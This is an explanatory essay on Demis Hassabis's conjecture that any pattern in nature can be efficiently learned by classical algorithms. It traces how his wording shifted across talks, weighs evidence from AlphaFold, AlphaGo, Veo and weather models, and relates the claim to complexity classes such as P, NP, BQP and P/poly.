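# Hassabis's conjecture that any pattern in nature can be learned efficiently

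## What does the conjecture say, and what does it leave out?

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Near the end of his Nobel lecture on 8 December, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he showed a slide headed "What are the limits of classical systems?" On it he proposed that "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature" is one that "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm".

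Hassabis conjectures that an ordinary computer, given enough examples of something nature does, can find the pattern and use it to make predictions with a reasonable amount of computation. If he is right, AI programs on ordinary hardware could in time predict the behaviour of cells and materials, and perhaps of quantum systems for which many physicists expect to need quantum computers. He has put the idea forward in everyday language in lectures and interviews, and his wording has varied, so anyone who wants to test it first has to decide which version to test.

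### The terms it borrows from computer science

A Turing machine is the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed list of rules. Given enough time and tape, it can compute anything a laptop or a data centre can. Computer scientists call such machines classical. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples. It is also a classical algorithm, because it runs on ordinary chips.

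A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits can take 2ⁿ ordinary numbers, which is why they are hard to simulate on a classical computer. Quantum computers cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Any advantage they have comes from needing far fewer steps.

An algorithm is "efficient", or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Suppose one algorithm needs n³ steps and another needs 2ⁿ. At n = 10 they need about the same number, 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 100 the first needs a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The second needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same machine some 40 trillion years. This kind of growth makes brute force hopeless on Hassabis's favourite examples.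 He puts the number of possible shapes of a typical protein at about 10³⁰⁰ and the number of possible positions in the board game Go at 10¹⁷⁰.

Three classes of yes-or-no problems come up throughout the debate:

- P contains the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose yes answers a classical computer can check in polynomial time, once somebody supplies the evidence. A completed sudoku grid is quick to check, however long it took to fill in. Every problem in P is also in NP, and whether the two classes are the same is the open "P versus NP" question.
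- BQP contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. It includes all of P, and most researchers believe it includes more.

Factoring large numbers into primes is the standard candidate for a problem in BQP but outside P. Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it in 1994, but nobody has published a classical one.

### How the wording has moved

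Hassabis was making a version of the argument before he went to Stockholm. In November 2024 he spoke with the mathematician Hannah Fry at a forum on AI for science. The podcast listing for the recording, Google DeepMind's *AI for Science* (2024), includes quantum computing and "the surprising power of Turing machines" among the topics. A blog post from the same month, *Can AI "Beat" Quantum Computing?* (2024), paraphrases him as saying that all the important real-world problems have enough structure for a classical solution, and that the challenge is to "pre-compute" a model that finds it. This second-hand summary limits the claim to problems that people consider important, whereas his Nobel slide a few weeks later covered every pattern in nature.

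Hassabis repeated the broad claim in March 2025, in a Cambridge lecture with the same title as his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*. This time he used the words "my conjecture" for a much milder statement, that classical machines "can do a lot more than we previously gave them credit for". He called the sentence from the slide "one potential idea" and explained that a pattern found in nature is one that "has some real structure, physical structure". The report on the university's website, *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, prints the sentence without this explanation, so its readers saw the wider claim.

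Hassabis gave his fullest explanation in July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He said that Nobel lecturers are by tradition supposed to be "a little bit provocative" and that he wanted to follow the tradition. He still defended the claim, arguing that natural systems have learnable structure because they survived long processes of selection, and he named some things that might fall outside it. By the end of that answer he was talking about "most things in nature that we're interested in".

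In December 2025, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*, Hassabis said that nobody has found anything non-computable in the universe, and agreed when Fry added "so far". This doesn't support the conjecture, which requires that a machine can reproduce a process quickly. A process counts as computable if a Turing machine can reproduce it, however long it takes.

The most recent of these wordings is also the most cautious. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation for the journal *Daedalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), the claim is that "Maybe in the limit most natural systems can be simulated or learned". This version replaces "any" with "most" and includes simulation as well as learning. The phrase "in the limit" does not specify when this would be possible or what resources it would take.

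The conjecture does not come up in the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* of February 2026, where Hassabis went only as far as calling the brain an approximate Turing machine. In August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), a news agency report, he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture".

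### What each phrase leaves open

Hassabis doesn't define "pattern" on the slide. When he spoke to Fridman, he contrasted patterns with randomness, saying that a uniform space of possibilities contains nothing to learn, so no model will help search it. In that sense, a pattern is a regularity that a learner can exploit, so calling something a pattern already assumes part of the conjecture's conclusion.

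In the phrase "generated or found in nature", the word "generated" could extend the conjecture beyond natural objects such as proteins and planets. A quantum computer and a chip that encrypts messages are both physical objects that obey the laws of nature. If their outputs count as patterns that nature can generate, the conjecture covers them too, although they seem to be among the patterns a classical learner is least likely to learn efficiently.

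"Efficiently" is the least well-specified part of the conjecture. On the slide, Hassabis describes using "a massive amount of pre-compute upfront" to develop a good model, which then explores the possible solutions in polynomial time. Precompute is his word for the heavy computation that goes into training before anyone asks a particular question. The polynomial limit applies only to the exploration, although the conjecture is that discovery will be efficient as well. Without some limit on precompute, the conjecture is easy to satisfy, because one could in principle work out the answer to every question up to a certain size, store the answers in a gigantic table and look them up. A testable version would have to limit the training computation, the size of the model and the number of examples, and define the "size" of a problem. For a protein, the length of the chain is a natural choice, but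 for a mountain or a living cell it is much less obvious what to count.

The phrase "discovered and modelled" covers two tasks, and a learner can succeed at one and fail at the other. Discovery is finding the rule behind the data, and evaluation is computing what the rule predicts in a new case. An astronomer who infers the law of gravity from a planet's recorded positions has made a discovery, and working out where the planet will be next March is evaluation. With a good cipher, anyone who has the key can do the evaluation quickly, but an outsider who sees only scrambled messages may never discover the key. The electrons in a complicated molecule can pose the opposite difficulty. Physicists can write down the Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that fixes a quantum system's energies and how it changes over time, and still have no fast way to compute what follows from it.

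The conjecture's meaning also depends on how accurate a model must be, and in how many cases. Hassabis told Manyika that AlphaFold finds the right shape "maybe not perfectly" but well enough for practical purposes. That standard is sensible for a biologist, but it is much looser than the one in most theorems about P and NP, which concern exact answers on every input, including the hardest ones.

The last phrase, "classical learning algorithm", rules out quantum computers and seems to require learning from data. Hassabis does not apply the second condition strictly. When Fridman asked about cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by one simple local rule, Hassabis answered that a classical computer could probably just run the system forward. But that requires already having the rule rather than discovering it, and a conjecture about what computers can simulate differs from one about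 what they can learn.

### The exceptions

Hassabis's main exception is for things that are abstract or man-made, and his example is factoring. He told Fridman that if there is no pattern in the numbers, a computer can only use brute force, and "maybe" that calls for a quantum computer. But he allowed that there might be patterns. In *Daedalus* he goes further and suspects that numbers hold quite a lot of structure, because people developed mathematics to describe a world that has structure.

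Both parts of this exception raise problems. Go is a human invention, but one of his two leading examples of the method at work is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so being man-made evidently does not put a thing out of reach. The blog post on his forum remarks cites a well-established result that a quantum computer gains at most a polynomial speed-up on a problem with no structure at all. Shor's algorithm does much better on factoring because it exploits a hidden repetition in the arithmetic. Factoring therefore contains a pattern that quantum computers can use but no published classical method can find quickly, so having structure is not the same as being learnable by a classical computer.

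Chaotic systems are a more tentative exception. Tiny differences in their starting state grow until predictions fail, and Hassabis grants that they "could be difficult to model". Much of that difficulty lies in measurement, which a limit on computing steps would not capture. Each extension of a forecast requires a few more correct digits in the description of the starting state, and instruments have limited precision. He is more hopeful about fluids, many of which are chaotic, because Google's video generator Veo produces convincing liquids after training on video alone. But a splash can look convincing without being the one that would actually occur, which is what a forecast has to predict.

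Hassabis places cellular automata "right on the boundary". He expects that a classical computer could model most of them, and most emergent systems.

### Information before matter

The conjecture is part of a larger view of physics. Hassabis believes that information is the most fundamental unit of the universe, more so than energy and matter, and that all three can be converted into one another. Kantrowitz interviewed him about this belief in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. Hassabis explains partly through history why physicists see things differently. Claude Shannon, Turing and John von Neumann developed the theory of information and computation after physicists had laid their foundations, so the theory had to fit into an existing framework. Hassabis told Manyika that perhaps it should have been the other way around.

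Hassabis thinks the conjecture, if true, would support this view. Physicists take the universe to be a quantum system and expect its complexity to be too much for classical machines. If classical machines can model far more of it than expected, Hassabis would suspect that the universe has a simpler underlying description. He already questions "whether our current understanding of quantum systems is the whole story".

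The conjecture, if true, would be fairly weak support for the view that information is more basic than matter. An accurate model that takes little compute is evidence that the system it describes is regular, and a physicist who thinks matter is more basic can accept that. The information-first view doesn't need the conjecture either. The basic information in the universe could be quantum information, held in something like qubits, in which case the world would consist entirely of information and still be too hard for a classical computer to model.

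### Three readings

Hassabis's various statements fit three different claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

Taken literally, the conjecture on Hassabis's Nobel slide covers everything a physical process can produce, including the output of quantum computers and cipher chips. A single physical pattern that no classical algorithm can learn efficiently would refute it.

The restricted reading covers only systems that some process of selection has shaped, so a counterexample would have to be one of those systems. Hassabis speaks of "survival of the stablest" and applies the idea to nonliving things as well, including mountains under weathering and the orbits of planets.

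The practical reading is that classical learning will work for most of the systems scientists care about. This reading fits the forum remarks and the *Daedalus* wording. One counterexample would not refute it, but it is closer to a forecast about research than to a law of nature. Checking it requires counting successes and failures across many fields.

Hassabis argues mostly for the restricted reading, which risks being circular. Suppose physicists find a material whose behaviour no classical algorithm can learn. A defender can reply that the material isn't natural in the relevant sense, because selection never shaped it or because it lacks the right sort of structure. If defenders answer every failure this way, "natural" comes to mean "learnable", and the conjecture becomes the claim that learnable things are learnable. The Cambridge gloss tends towards this circularity because it makes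 structure part of what it is to be found in nature. The breadth of "survival of the stablest" adds to the problem. Almost any object that has lasted long enough for someone to study it has survived something, so the restriction excludes very little unless a defender invokes it to dismiss a counterexample.

The conjecture would be testable if it came with a criterion that researchers could check before trying to learn a system. Hassabis hints at one when he tells Fridman that proteins must have an energy landscape with a gradient, a slope that leads towards the right shape. Researchers could check whether a system has such a landscape, and then test the conjecture by seeing separately whether learning algorithms succeed on that system.

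Fridman proposed formalizing this with a new complexity class of "learnable natural systems". Hassabis replied that, in his "few moments of spare time", he was working with a few colleagues on whether there should be a new class of problems that neural networks can solve and that corresponds to systems in nature. The conjecture would also need an argument that natural systems belong to such a class, and making that argument would be harder than defining the class. The definition could not simply assume that they belong to it. When Manyika later asked whether P versus NP and other known limits on computation stand in the way, Hassabis agreed that they are the interesting limits to test. He then cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold again as evidence and did not define a class.

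## Do AlphaFold and similar systems support it?

Hassabis's main evidence is that two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, handled problems that had looked hopeless for ordinary computers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast and elsewhere, he reasons from them in four steps:

1. The space of possible answers is far too large to check one by one.
2. Nature finds the answer quickly anyway, so the space must have some structure that leads towards it.
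3. A neural network can learn that structure from examples or from a simulation.
4. The trained network then guides a search through a tiny part of the space.

### Levinthal's paradox

The first two steps restate a puzzle that the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal described in 1969. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can rotate at many joints, and a chain of 150 amino acids has about 300 joints. If each joint can take ten positions, the chain has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, the figure Hassabis uses. A protein that tried ten trillion (10¹³) shapes a second would need 10²⁸⁷ seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Real proteins fold within milliseconds, enough time at that rate to try about 10¹⁰ shapes. On his Nobel slides, Hassabis concludes that something in the protein's energy landscape must guide the folding.

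Go has fewer possibilities, but brute force fails there too. A computer checking 10¹³ positions a second would need 10¹⁵⁷ seconds to get through all 10¹⁷⁰.

These numbers rule out checking every possibility, but a problem with that many possibilities can still be easy. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orderings, and anyone can sort one in a few minutes. If a protein's 300 joints settled independently, 3,000 trials would be enough to find the best position for each. Real joints affect each other, so folding is harder, but even modest structure can make an enormous search much smaller.

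The second step is sound for proteins. It shows that physics finds a protein's shape quickly, but not whether a computer can learn to do the same from the available data. The case that it can depends on what AlphaFold and similar programs have achieved.

### How the programs narrow the search

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion sequences. For its Go program, AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one neural network to pick out plausible moves, using records of human games and then games the program played against itself. If only five moves are worth considering at each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 625 sequences. A second network estimated who was likely to win from a given position, so the program didn't have to play every sequence to the end of the game.

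AlphaFold 2 (2020) starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across many species are probably neighbours. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of such pairs are close in space. The program can also use the known structures of related proteins as templates. A network uses this information to estimate how every pair of amino acids is arranged, and a further stage turns the estimates into three-dimensional coordinates. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back through the network several times to refine it.

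The fourth step of Hassabis's argument fits AlphaGo better than AlphaFold 2, because AlphaGo compares many possible lines of play, whereas AlphaFold 2 produces a structure directly and improves it over a few rounds.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on a public archive of roughly 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had worked out over several decades. In 2020 the program entered CASP14, the 14th round of a biennial contest to predict structures that laboratories have not yet released. Its average error was less than one ångström, about the width of an atom. Hassabis describes an error of that size as the threshold for being useful to experimenters. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem.

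Moult's verdict covered one well-defined task. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* lists other problems that remain open, including how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. In August 2026, after the breakup, Moult told a journalist that these problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

### What has AlphaFold learned?

AlphaFold might have learned how a protein's chemistry determines its shape, or it might have learned regularities in evolved proteins that usually accompany particular shapes. Either would count as a pattern, but only the chemistry would apply equally well to proteins that evolution never produced. Recent tests suggest that AlphaFold relies heavily on the evolutionary regularities.

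Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, ran AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, on 400 proteins whose structures became public after its training data ended. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the real structure. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.54 when they left out the related sequences. They found that a few very distantly related sequences were enough to stabilise the program's internal representation of a protein. They suggest that AlphaFold 3 works rather like an advanced system for recognising known types of fold.

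Computer-generated proteins show the same dependence. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a simulated protein with a fold unknown in nature. AlphaFold 3's confidence in its prediction was 41.6 out of 100 when it was given only the protein's sequence, and 95.9 when it was also given related sequences from the simulation. ESMFold, a program that needs no related sequences, reached 91.1, so the dependence may come from AlphaFold's design and be avoidable with other learning algorithms. These figures are the programs' own estimates of their accuracy. The dependence also appears in natural RNA. According to *Has AlphaFold3 achieved success for RNA?*, AlphaFold 3 fails on "orphan" families, for which the available data contain no clues to the structure.

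Related sequences still help prediction systems win contests. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Chinese news-agency report, describes the system that took several first places at CASP17. The system runs multiple prediction programs side by side and gives them expanded evolutionary information.

AlphaFold's dependence on related protein sequences fits the restricted reading of the conjecture, which covers only things that selection has shaped. Evolution has in effect tested millions of variants of each protein family, and the genomes of living organisms record the ones that survived. But this record also makes proteins an unusually favourable case, because mountains and orbits have no similar record of related versions for scientists to compare.

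AlphaFold also does less well when one protein has several shapes. Lee and Porter review tests on fold-switching proteins, which rearrange themselves substantially as they work and may make up 4–5% of all proteins. Researchers generated about 300,000 predictions for 92 such proteins whose alternative shapes were in the training data, and the success rate was 35%. For proteins whose alternative shapes were not in the training data, AlphaFold-based methods succeeded in one case out of seven. Memorization can't explain all of AlphaFold's successes, because a version retrained without alternative shapes still predicted 57% of those in a broader test. But that version's successes involved small or moderate changes in shape, and it systematically failed on fold-switching proteins.

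In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on deliberately ruined binding sites. In one test, they took a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced every amino acid touching the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of what had held the ATP in place, but all four programs still put it in its old position. The researchers then filled the site with bulky amino acids that should have pushed the ATP out, and two programs still left it entirely inside. Across 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the old position in more than half the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

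A defender of the restricted reading could object that no natural protein has such a binding site. The test also relies on chemical reasoning about where the molecule should go. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) avoids both problems by comparing AlphaFold 3's predictions with measured structures of proteins that differ by a single mutation. AlphaFold 3 missed substantial structural changes caused by mutations. It did worse than a baseline based on the ordinary variation between repeated measurements of the same protein.

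Some of these weaknesses may be temporary. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four programs on 2,600 cases of small molecules bound to proteins. Accuracy fell as the cases became less like the training data. Boltz-2, a later program trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, did no better on unfamiliar cases. But Isomorphic Labs (February 2026), the drug-discovery company Hassabis started, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in the same benchmark. AlphaFold 3's accuracy on those cases was therefore not the best a classical learner can achieve.

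Imperfect predictions can also be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier trials in which chemists searched for new binding molecules using either AlphaFold 2 models or structures determined in the laboratory. They found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality, with each. This supports the practical reading of the conjecture, which only requires a model to work well enough for scientists to use it.

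### Survival of the stablest

Hassabis expects that what worked for proteins will work elsewhere because of "survival of the stablest", the idea that selection gives lasting things a learnable structure. In his *Daedalus* conversation with Manyika, his examples are the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet.

Stability makes some things easier to predict. A stable system returns to the same state after a small disturbance, so a forecaster can ignore many details of how it started. A protein chain, for example, usually folds into the same shape even though water molecules jostle it differently each time, and natural selection tends to eliminate chains that fold unreliably.

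But something can last without having a predictable pattern. Many of the Moon's craters have survived for billions of years. A neural network could learn their typical sizes and profiles, but it couldn't use a map of one half of the Moon to predict where the craters are on the other half, because the impacts were close to random.

Even when there is a rule, learning it may take too much data. Suppose a system's behaviour depends on 50 features, each present or absent, and every combination has its own arbitrary outcome. There are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and observing some gives no information about the rest. To rule out systems like this, Hassabis would have to show that selection favours simple relationships between the parts, as well as parts that last.

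His three examples don't show this. An orbit is easy to predict for centuries because a few numbers and the law of gravity describe it. Over longer periods the planets disturb one another, and errors in the calculated positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. The planets have lasted for 4.5 billion years, but an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would become 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years.

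A mountain's shape depends on its rock, its climate and accidents such as landslides. A model could learn what eroded mountains generally look like without being able to work out the shape of a particular ridge. Modelling a whole cell is still a hope, and Hassabis told Manyika that it will require doing "much better" than AlphaFold 3, which predicts how molecules interact in pairs. He suggests starting with a single pathway, and then perhaps a yeast cell.

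AlphaGo's success can't support the claim that selection makes things learnable, because no natural process selected Go. One could reply that people kept playing Go because it has patterns that minds can learn, but this would extend "selection" to human inventions, which Hassabis treats as possible exceptions. A simpler explanation for AlphaGo's success is that Go has exact rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games. DeepMind gave AlphaGo the rules, so it never had to discover how the game works. AlphaGo showed that a classical computer can learn to choose good moves in a known system. It succeeded by beating people, and nobody knows how close its moves were to the best possible ones.

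### Fluids on video

Hassabis's other favourite evidence is the video generator Veo. He told Fridman that physicists have traditionally considered fluid equations intractable for classical systems, and that Veo must be extracting some underlying structure from its training videos.

Fluids are a poor test of what classical computers can do, because classical computers have simulated them for decades. The difficulty is how much computation turbulence takes. Engineers describe how turbulent a flow is with its Reynolds number, and by the usual estimate, the computation needed to simulate every eddy grows as roughly the cube of that number. A tenfold increase therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation. This is often impractical, but the growth is polynomial, so a learned shortcut would save a great deal of computation without making an exponential problem polynomial.

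Veo's physics is also unreliable. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten video generators on everyday events, such as a lamp lighting when someone turns its switch. Veo 3.1's videos were both physically plausible and faithful to the description in 36.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for the best system, Seedance 2.5. Many of the failed videos didn't show the described event at all, so these figures understate how often the physics looked right. Veo did best on optics, at 48%, which fits Hassabis's praise for its lighting.

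Physics-IQ, a benchmark with 66 real experiments, tests prediction rather than plausibility. It gives a model the start of an event and compares the model's continuation with a recording. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark's creators filmed each experiment twice. The difference between the two takes shows how closely even a perfect model could match the recording. The original study found little relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched the physics. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports that several models trained specifically to improve their physics, not including Veo, scored between about 28 and 46 out of 100.

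*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models respond to a change in conditions. An unpeeled orange floats because its peel holds air, while a peeled one sinks, but Seedance 2.5 showed both floating. It got both outcomes right in 24.8% of 222 such pairs, the best result of the ten models tested, which did not include Veo. The video models often showed the familiar outcome after the reason for it had been removed, much as AlphaFold 3 often left molecules in ruined binding sites.

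These results make Veo weaker evidence for the conjecture, but they don't refute it. The conjecture is about what a classical learner can achieve in principle, and future models may do much better.

### Weather, chaos and statistics

Weather forecasting is stronger evidence, because meteorologists can check a forecast against what happens. Hassabis's Nobel slides list DeepMind's weather model, GraphCast, published in 2023. It learned from 39 years of past weather and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures in DeepMind's comparison. However, it was trained on reconstructions of the state of the whole atmosphere, which forecasters had made by combining raw observations with a conventional physics model.

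Chaos limits how far ahead any such forecast can go. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 100 times its original size. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 13 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would add only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, better measurements would help less than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster and spread to larger ones. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks. A better learning algorithm can bring forecasts closer to this limit but can't remove it.

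A system's trajectory is what it does at each moment, such as whether it rains in London on 14 March, while its statistics describe how often things happen, such as how many rainy days London has in a typical March. Chaos can make trajectories unpredictable while leaving the statistics stable. If the conjecture covers only statistics, chaotic systems are no longer obvious counterexamples, and a video model that produces typical splashes has learned part of what the conjecture requires.

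The conjecture would promise much less if it covered only the statistics of a system's behaviour. Someone planning an evacuation needs to know where a particular storm will go. Statistics can also be hard to predict. Fold-switching proteins are difficult for AlphaFold partly because biologists want to know the whole range of shapes and how common each one is. Hassabis hasn't said which kind of prediction he means. His protein example concerns a particular answer, while his praise for Veo mostly concerns typical behaviour.

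### How DeepMind chooses its problems

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed three criteria for a problem that suits AI: a massive space of possible combinations, a clear objective to optimise, and plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that protein folding had "all the right ingredients".

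These criteria are sensible for choosing projects, but they make the successes weak evidence about "any" pattern in nature. Requiring plenty of data excludes systems that would take too many examples to learn. If a system instead has an accurate and efficient simulator, a computer can already model it. The criteria therefore rule out some of the likeliest counterexamples.

A success is weak evidence for the conjecture if it was likely whether or not the conjecture is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project meeting the criteria has a 90% chance of success if the conjecture is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Ten successes in a row would then only about triple the odds in favour of the conjecture. If the chances for a natural system picked at random were instead 90% and 30%, a single success would triple the odds.

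Hassabis could reply that the range of successes keeps growing. Kohli describes programs that predict the effects of genetic mutations, and one called GNoME that proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. DeepMind has also trained a system to control the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor. Kohli looks for hard problems, ones that scientists don't expect traditional methods to solve within ten years.

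This is a good defense of the practical reading. If problems that once lacked data or a simulator keep becoming suitable for AI, the criteria may exclude less and less of science. This defense supports the literal reading much less, since the new successes mostly meet the same criteria. GNoME, for example, learned from about 48,000 known stable materials, more than half of which came from conventional computation. Isomorphic's gain on unfamiliar binding cases is more informative than another success of this kind, because outside researchers had grouped those cases by how little they resembled the training data.

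## What does complexity theory say about it?

Below the conjecture on his Nobel slide, Hassabis added that if classical systems can model certain types of quantum systems, there could be "big implications for complexity theory including P=NP". This conflates two questions. Whether classical computers can quickly simulate every quantum system is roughly the question of whether P equals BQP, while P versus NP is only about classical computers.

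A proof that P equals BQP would not settle P versus NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of the hardest problems in NP, called "NP-complete" problems, would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that even a quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they are right, a classical computer that could efficiently simulate every quantum computer still couldn't solve them in polynomial time.

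The slide makes more sense if modelling a system means finding its lowest-energy state. That task can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for some arrangements of simple magnets. An algorithm that always found this state quickly would prove that P equals NP. But physical systems often fail to reach their lowest-energy state, so such an algorithm would do more than imitate nature.

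In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis said, "I suspect P is not equal to NP", and added that some problems may be intractable without, say, a quantum computer. Factoring may be one of them, but few researchers expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he agreed that P versus NP is a physics question if the universe is made of information. Physics determines which computers people can build, but P and NP are defined by Turing machines, so the answer doesn't depend on physical laws.

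The question is still open, although AI systems have recently proved several results close to it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ, from 97% to 95%, after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and in November he put it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT requires exponential time. 3-SAT is an NP-complete problem in which n variables must each be set to true or false to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential, though it isn't polynomial, so "NP-hard" can't be read as "needs exponential time". OpenAI announced a similar algorithm, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts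 to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

### Why proteins fold even though folding is NP-hard

The simplest widely used model of protein folding treats the chain as a string of beads on a grid. Some beads repel water and the others attract it, and the best fold puts as many water-repelling beads as possible next to each other. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. They showed how to turn any case of a known NP-complete problem into a string of beads whose best fold gives the answer.

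Real proteins nevertheless fold in milliseconds. This does not contradict NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case. The strings in the proof are designed to be difficult, while evolution tends to eliminate proteins that get stuck partway through folding. According to a reader's comment under Aaronson (2019), Aaronson gave this Darwinian explanation that year in his talk *NP-complete Problems and Physics*.

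Physical systems also get stuck in states above their lowest energy. When a liquid cools quickly into a glass, its molecules freeze in a disordered arrangement with more energy than a crystal would have. Proteins can misfold, and cells make "chaperone" proteins that help others fold. Even a correctly folded protein may not be at its lowest energy, since many proteins can clump into fibres that are more stable than their working shape.

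Aaronson discussed such cases in his 2005 survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* and tested one himself. Soap films stretched between pegs are supposed to form the shortest network connecting the pegs, and finding that network is an NP-hard problem. He dipped pegs held between two glass plates into soapy water and found that the films did not always form the shortest network.

NP-hardness is therefore poor evidence against the conjecture. A model of a glass only has to predict where the molecules get stuck, not find the lowest-energy arrangement, which they don't reach. AlphaFold's success is also poor evidence that NP-hard problems are easier than theorists think, because evolved proteins probably aren't hard cases.

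Aaronson often meets people who think it's obvious that "in real life, P=NP". They point out that programs for solving problems like 3-SAT do very well in practice and that physical systems settle easily into low-energy states. He asks them why they aren't rich from mining Bitcoin, which means searching for a number that a scrambling function turns into an output below a set threshold. One reader objected that this search becomes a 3-SAT problem with a few million conditions. An algorithm that takes n³ steps for n conditions would need 2.7 × 10¹⁹ steps for three million, or about 850 years at a billion steps a second. So Bitcoin's survival is evidence against a fast practical method, but not against every polynomial-time one.

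Another reader asked Aaronson whether some natural principle might make practical problems easy. He replied that there is a universal principle that "all easy problems are easy", and that the challenge is to work out which problems those are. The same challenge applies to the restricted reading of the conjecture.

### Precompute as advice

Complexity theorists have studied something very similar to precompute since at least 1980 under the name "advice", although Hassabis told Manyika that precompute "is not normally considered in these kinds of scenarios". An algorithm with advice receives an extra string for each input size n. The string can depend on n but not on the particular input, and its length can grow no faster than a fixed power of n. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time with such advice.

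A trained neural network fits this definition well. Its weights are the advice, because training fixes them before anyone asks a question and the same weights serve every question of a given size. If the number of weights grows polynomially with question size, any problem that a series of such networks can solve is in P/poly. The limit on the advice's length rules out the table of stored answers, which would need about 10³⁰ entries to cover every 100-bit question.

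P/poly does not limit the computation used to produce the advice. The advice could even include answers that no Turing machine can compute, such as whether the nth computer program ever stops running. P/poly therefore allows far more than any real training run could achieve, and no polynomial-size network could solve a problem outside it, however long the network was trained.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave the main reason to think that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, even with polynomial-length advice. They proved that otherwise the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently harder classes, would collapse to its second level. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether something exists, such as a way to complete a sudoku. Problems at higher levels alternate "there is" with "for every", for example, whether there is a move for White so that, for every reply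 by Black, there is a further move that wins. Most researchers believe that each extra alternation allows harder problems, so they doubt that the hierarchy collapses.

The proof starts with a question of the form "For every x, is there a y that passes a certain quick test?" If a small network could solve NP-complete problems, it could also be used to find a suitable y for any given x. The question then becomes whether there is a small network that, for every x, outputs a y that passes. A bad network can't produce a false "yes", because the test checks each y. This rewriting moves "there is" ahead of "for every", and repeating it reduces any longer chain of alternating "for every" and "there is" to two levels.

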